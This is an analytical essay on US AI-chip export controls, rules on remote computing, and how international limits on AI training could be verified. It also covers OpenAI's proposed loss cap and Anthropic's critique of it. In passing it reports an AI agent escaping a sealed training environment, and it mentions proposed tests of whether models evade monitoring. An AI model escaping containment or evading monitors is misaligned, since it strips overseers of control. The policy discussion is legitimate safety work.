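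Until recently most of this renting was legal. For about a year, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could apparently even buy Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips. Feith explains that the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule in May 2025 without formally replacing it, and that BIS clarified only on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence. Better tracking would not have helped, because no clear rule barred the chips from those places.

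A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is among the companies suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Most exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence because of the risk of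 diversion, though qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the working speed assumed earlier, that many chips would need just over a year to perform the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

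A developer might rent 700 chips at each of ten separate sites. That could work well for answering customers' questions, but it would be much less useful for a large training run, because the sites would have to share the work over a network, and BIS adds together data centres linked in this way.

Location checks can't identify the customer. That is a harder problem, because a Chinese company could rent computing power through an intermediary that looks independent. ChinaTalk argues that the United States needs a "know your customer" scheme, like banks' identity checks, just to learn how much computing power China is using.

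Early market signs suggest the rule is having some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to reports that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19. The price could have fallen for other reasons, such as a larger supply of chips.

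### What less compute does to the models

Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Business Times.

A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. If each new model were as competitive on its release date as before, yearly releases would put Moonshot an extra three months behind on average, and an extra six months behind just before each release. That would noticeably widen the American lead.

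This is a company's forecast, relayed anonymously about a week after the rule took effect. Moonshot may find other computing power, or its staff may be exaggerating the harm to explain a delayed model. The price of smuggled chips is stronger evidence that compute is scarce in China, because buyers are actually paying 50% to 100% extra.

Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. One source partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation (training on a stronger model's answers). The new chip rule could delay the release further, into 2027. The most direct report so far of enforcement slowing a Chinese model is therefore about OpenAI and Anthropic monitoring accounts, which doesn't require chip controls.

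tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and looks relatively easy to fix. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. A single figure for how far China is behind does not show how large each part is, so it cannot show how much the gap would widen if smuggling stopped.

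Developers can also do more with the chips they have. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size, but the company has an obvious interest in saying so. CNAS cites research finding that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a little over two months of progress would make up for an 18% cut in compute. American developers benefit from similar progress, however, so this would help China make up for the cut but not necessarily catch up.

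A developer short of chips could protect its next big training run by serving fewer customers, in which case better enforcement would reduce its market share more than its capability. This may be harder if the missing chips are Blackwells, whose speed and memory make them especially useful for large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwells made up roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

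### Does tracking drive customers away?

Opponents of tracking worry that it could reduce the American share of the chip market. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns that foreign buyers may choose suppliers they see as more neutral, perhaps from Europe or Israel. Transformer says they might turn to Huawei.

China has already reacted. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for sale in China. CSIS reports that the regulator cited American experts' claims that the chips could reveal users' locations or be shut down remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips had any back doors.

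China later restricted imports of the H20, after buying almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI. This is the best evidence that talk of tracking can reduce sales, but the Chinese government also wants its developers to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to restrict the H20 whether or not it believed the claims about tracking.

For other countries, CSIS relies on comparisons. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly over fears that the US could control the jets through their software. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have given it access to encrypted messages. Foreign companies responded by advertising products without such access.

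These cases show the worry is reasonable, but they provide no estimate of lost chip sales. Buyers of encryption also had good alternatives. Feith cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million from American companies. By that estimate, even if Huawei exported every chip it made, it could replace only about 1% to 2% of the American supply.

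The risk is greater over a decade, since buyers that distrust American chips can start investing in alternatives now. Nvidia plans to make its tracking tool compulsory for foreign companies that rent out chips, which should provide better evidence than the example of fighter jets. If those companies start ordering from other suppliers, the critics' case will be much stronger.

### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

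CSIS reports that the Chinese government has used earlier American controls to justify large investments in domestic chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads. CNAS puts spending through China's main state chip fund at close to $100 billion. If controls help Chinese companies become competitive sooner, the United States could gain a few months' lead now and face a stronger rival later.

Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls, and that it was seeking independence in chips long before 2022. He also cites figures showing that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

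His examples show that China doesn't need export controls to motivate it to build an industry, but controls could still affect how fast it does so. The performance gap is more relevant, but it could widen because Nvidia is improving quickly, even while Huawei's output grows. Feith and the researchers he cites favour strict controls, and Nvidia gains from looser ones, so independent measurements of Huawei's output and chip quality would be especially useful.

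This argument is mostly about the controls themselves. Better enforcement would have a smaller additional effect, mainly by reducing the supply of smuggled Nvidia chips, which compete with Huawei's inside China. Developers would then have to buy more from Huawei. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, the extra demand would mostly raise its prices, which would still give it more money to invest.

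Tracking Nvidia's chips would miss another leak. CSIS says Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Those chips were for Huawei's own products, so they would not report to an American server.

### Could verified chips sell more widely?

Supporters of verification argue that it could increase American chip sales. If the government can check where chips are and who uses them, it has less reason to refuse an export. CSIS recommends a voluntary scheme in which companies that accept checks would get easier access to American technology. CNAS favours selling chips, with safeguards, to partners such as the United Arab Emirates. A 2025 agreement would allow the Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

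The November rule creates an opportunity for such a scheme. A Malaysian data centre that serves local hospitals may now have to wait for a licence because other companies in Malaysia might send chips to China. If the data centre could prove that its chips were still in the building and show who its customers are, BIS could approve its orders faster.

No sales figures support this proposal yet. The exemption in the new rule depends on whether a buyer is American-owned, and accepting location checks is not enough to qualify. BIS could test the proposal by offering quick decisions to a group of foreign data centres that accept checks, then comparing their purchases and any missing chips with those of similar companies.

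US sales policy may matter more than either tracking or smuggling. In December 2025 the administration said it would allow sales to China of the H200, which is as fast as an H100 but has more memory. BIS then set new licensing terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Feith says China had received no H200s under this policy by April 2026, possibly because the Chinese government was resisting them. If China bought 330,000 H200s, it would gain as much computing power as it would lose if smuggling fell to half of Epoch AI's central estimate.

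## Would the ability to verify let rivals agree on limits?

Export controls are meant to keep a rival behind. The alternative is an agreement that both sides will hold back, but neither wants to do so alone. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a sealed training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

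Governments have the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that would help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction unless its developer secured it. If one country takes care and its rival does not, the careful country still faces attacks made with the rival's system, and it has weakened its own industry.

### When cheating stops paying

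Suppose two countries can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each scores 3, and if both race, each scores 1. If one races while the other slows down, the one that races scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so without checks both race and score 1, although both would prefer 3.

Now suppose they sign a limit and one of them considers cheating. Undetected cheating gains it an amount G, here 1 point. If inspectors catch it, it loses an amount L. Say that is 2 points because the agreement collapses into a race, plus 2 more from sanctions, so L is four times G. If the probability of detection is p, cheating does not pay when

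p × L > (1 − p) × G, or equivalently p > G ÷ (G + L).

With L at four times G, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, so inspectors who would catch just over one violation in five could deter cheating. But the threshold depends heavily on how much a cheater stands to gain. If a secret model were worth 10 points and L stayed at 4, inspectors would need to catch more than 71% of violations.

The 20% figure also depends on inspectors catching the cheat before it gains anything. If they find out only after the model is finished, the cheat keeps its 1-point gain and loses 4 points to the penalty, for a net loss of 3. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating then rises to 25%. The penalty may shrink as well, because a country with a much better model could be harder to sanction. With a penalty of 2 points the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 1 point even certain detection does not deter.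 A government also can't easily prove that it has deleted every copy of an illegal model, whereas it can destroy illegal missiles in front of inspectors.

Training speed matters for the same reason. If inspectors have a 10% chance each month of noticing a secret training run, they have a 34% chance of catching a four-month run before it ends, but only a 19% chance of catching a two-month run. More efficient training could therefore push a working system of checks below the threshold.

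### Four claims to check, six ways to check them

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, consider rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They break the task of verification into four claims:

1. The developer really did the work it declared.
2. That work follows the rules.
3. The known groups of chips did no other large jobs.
4. There are no large groups of hidden chips.

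A rational cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If the checks on the four claims would catch 90%, 80%, 70% and 15% of violations, the cheat has about a 15% chance of being caught, which is too low to deter it in the example.

The report proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
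|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | Chips log traces of their own activity | Gives the fullest view of what chips do | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers a rival may distrust |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all activity | Can work with existing chips | Probably needs separate, trusted computers to re-run work |
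| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Almost ready to use | Few people may know, and they may stay loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | A country may be able to act alone | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

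Adding a check helps most where the existing one is weakest. Two independent checks that each catch 15% of violations together catch about 28%, enough to pass the 20% threshold. The second check adds much less if the same tactic can defeat both. For instance, a government that frightens its engineers into silence could disable both whistleblowing and interviews.

### What could start soon

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works through three goals: locating compute, showing that known compute is not running a large training job, and confirming that a model evaluation is authentic.

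For the first goal, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart would track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres, because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Export controls could help by keeping chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to take part.

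**Ruling out a large training run** is harder. A data centre could log the work its chips do, and a verifier could re-run samples of that work and check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about a month. If the verifier can account for 95% of their chip-hours, hiding such a run in the other 5% would take about 20 months. With 100,000 chips and the same share unexplained, it would take about two months.

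Another option is to limit the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only slow links to the outside. The group could still send answers to users, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates that a distributed training run requires. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code, though inspectors would have to visit the site.

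**Authenticating an evaluation** means showing that the tested model is the one in use, without exposing the model or the test. Sealed computing environments could do this. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted the idea with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a government. A secure process also can't fix a bad test, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of evaluation immature.

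They conclude that most of the methods they review need years of research first. One exception is a tamper-resistant processor attached to existing chips. They think engineers could design and test a version of it in under two years. Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious about the technical layers, which they expect people will be able to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. They think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

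### What inspections achieved in arms control

Rivals sometimes sign limits they cannot verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while building a huge secret weapons programme. The Soviet violation fits the deterrence condition, since the chance of detection was low and the treaty set no automatic penalty.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles had much stronger checks. American and Soviet inspectors watched missiles being destroyed and monitored each other's factories from outside. By 1991 the two countries had eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Inspections made a large, verified reduction possible, but they did not preserve the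 agreement after political relations worsened.

Iraq's nuclear programme shows why checking declarations may not be enough to verify limits on AI. During the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq had declared, but it could not establish that the declaration was complete. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret uranium enrichment programme, with some of the work done at a site they had been visiting. An AI inspector could likewise audit every declared training run and miss undeclared ones.

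The history only partly supports one account of the nuclear test-ban talks, which blames engineers for delaying a deal. In that account, they kept perfecting the monitoring system beyond what the governments needed, which let opponents argue that the guarantees were inadequate. In 1958, experts from both blocs agreed on a network of about 170 land stations. New American data then showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and physicists calculated that a large cavity could muffle a blast. Opponents used these findings, and the talks dragged on.

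But the findings described real ways to cheat, so "perfectionism" is only part of the explanation. By early 1963 the remaining dispute was also political: Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered three, which it regarded as a concession to spying. That summer they left out underground tests and agreed within two weeks to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. The lesson for AI is to start with limits that both sides can already check. But testing continued underground, and AI development could likewise move to whatever a narrow agreement leaves out.

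### OpenAI's proposed speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that AI companies could adopt themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.9 means the model gives the correct next word or word fragment a probability of about 41%, as a geometric average, and a loss of 0.7 means about 50%.

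*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects major new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross an agreed limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's reasoning. They would then set the next limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the approach a week later. Constantin notes that the post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

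Loss does have an advantage over compute, because it reflects improvements in efficiency. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A treaty that restricted only runs above that size would not have covered them.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The main thing loss omits is reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves through rewards for good work. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of a combined capability index.

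| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable.

The measure is also easy to game. A developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse without weakening the model, according to the summary of the argument in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions.

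Companies also divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 pieces, its loss per piece is 0.90. If another's splits it into 130, its loss per piece is 0.69, and that company appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Measuring loss per character would fix this, and OpenAI staff quickly said that such adjustments were not hard.

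The omission of later training is more serious, but the limit could still be useful. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that when loss stays the same, the capability scores of models with published weights rise 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, and companies facing a cap would put more effort into the other methods.

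Kaplan would add a measure of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the companies to verify the figures. These measures are better, but estimating the effect on research requires the kind of judgement for which METR's evidence at Anthropic could be read in several ways. Rival governments would probably find that estimate harder to agree on than a count of chips.

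### Would checks leak secrets?

Baker and colleagues point out that arms-control agreements have had to avoid revealing information that would endanger the inspected country. The problem could be worse in AI, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the product itself.

The objection is fairly weak for counting and locating chips. Those facts would do little to help a rival build a better model, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The objection is much stronger for checks on code, data and weights. Baker and colleagues would run these checks on sealed computers that accept a large amount of information but release only a result. A pass or fail is one bit, so 1,000 tests would reveal at most 1,000 bits, while a large model's weights contain trillions.

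This protection works only if the seal holds, and Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. Each side would also have to trust the hardware. China has already questioned whether Nvidia's chips contain back doors, so it might prefer external sensors that its own engineers had inspected. Until such equipment exists, a government has good reason to let inspectors count its chips but not see its models.

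### Is political will the real obstacle?

A government that expects to win the race may not want an agreement. In the scoring example, suppose one country values a race at 5 points because it is confident of winning. It would reject mutual restraint, worth 3, even if inspectors could detect every violation. Scher and Thiergart assume "substantial political will", so their work cannot show that better tools would create it.

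Baker and colleagues observe that lawmakers in both the United States and China have retreated from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. That fear may reflect a real verification problem, or it may be a convenient argument for politicians who oppose the rules anyway. The test-ban talks suggest that both politics and verification matter. The partial ban came less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, without any breakthrough in detecting underground tests. The crisis helps explain why Washington and Moscow wanted a deal then. They left underground tests out of the ban partly because those tests were hard to detect.

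The objection is therefore a good reason not to expect a treaty just because the technology improves, but it doesn't justify postponing the research. A crisis can change governments' minds in weeks, but many of the tools need years of work, and negotiators would have to use whatever was ready.

The United States and China could also test the objection by exchanging chip counts for their largest data centres and letting each other's inspectors check a few centres chosen at random. This would cost little, require no new technology and reveal no model weights. If either government refused even this, better verification tools would be unlikely to persuade it to accept limits.
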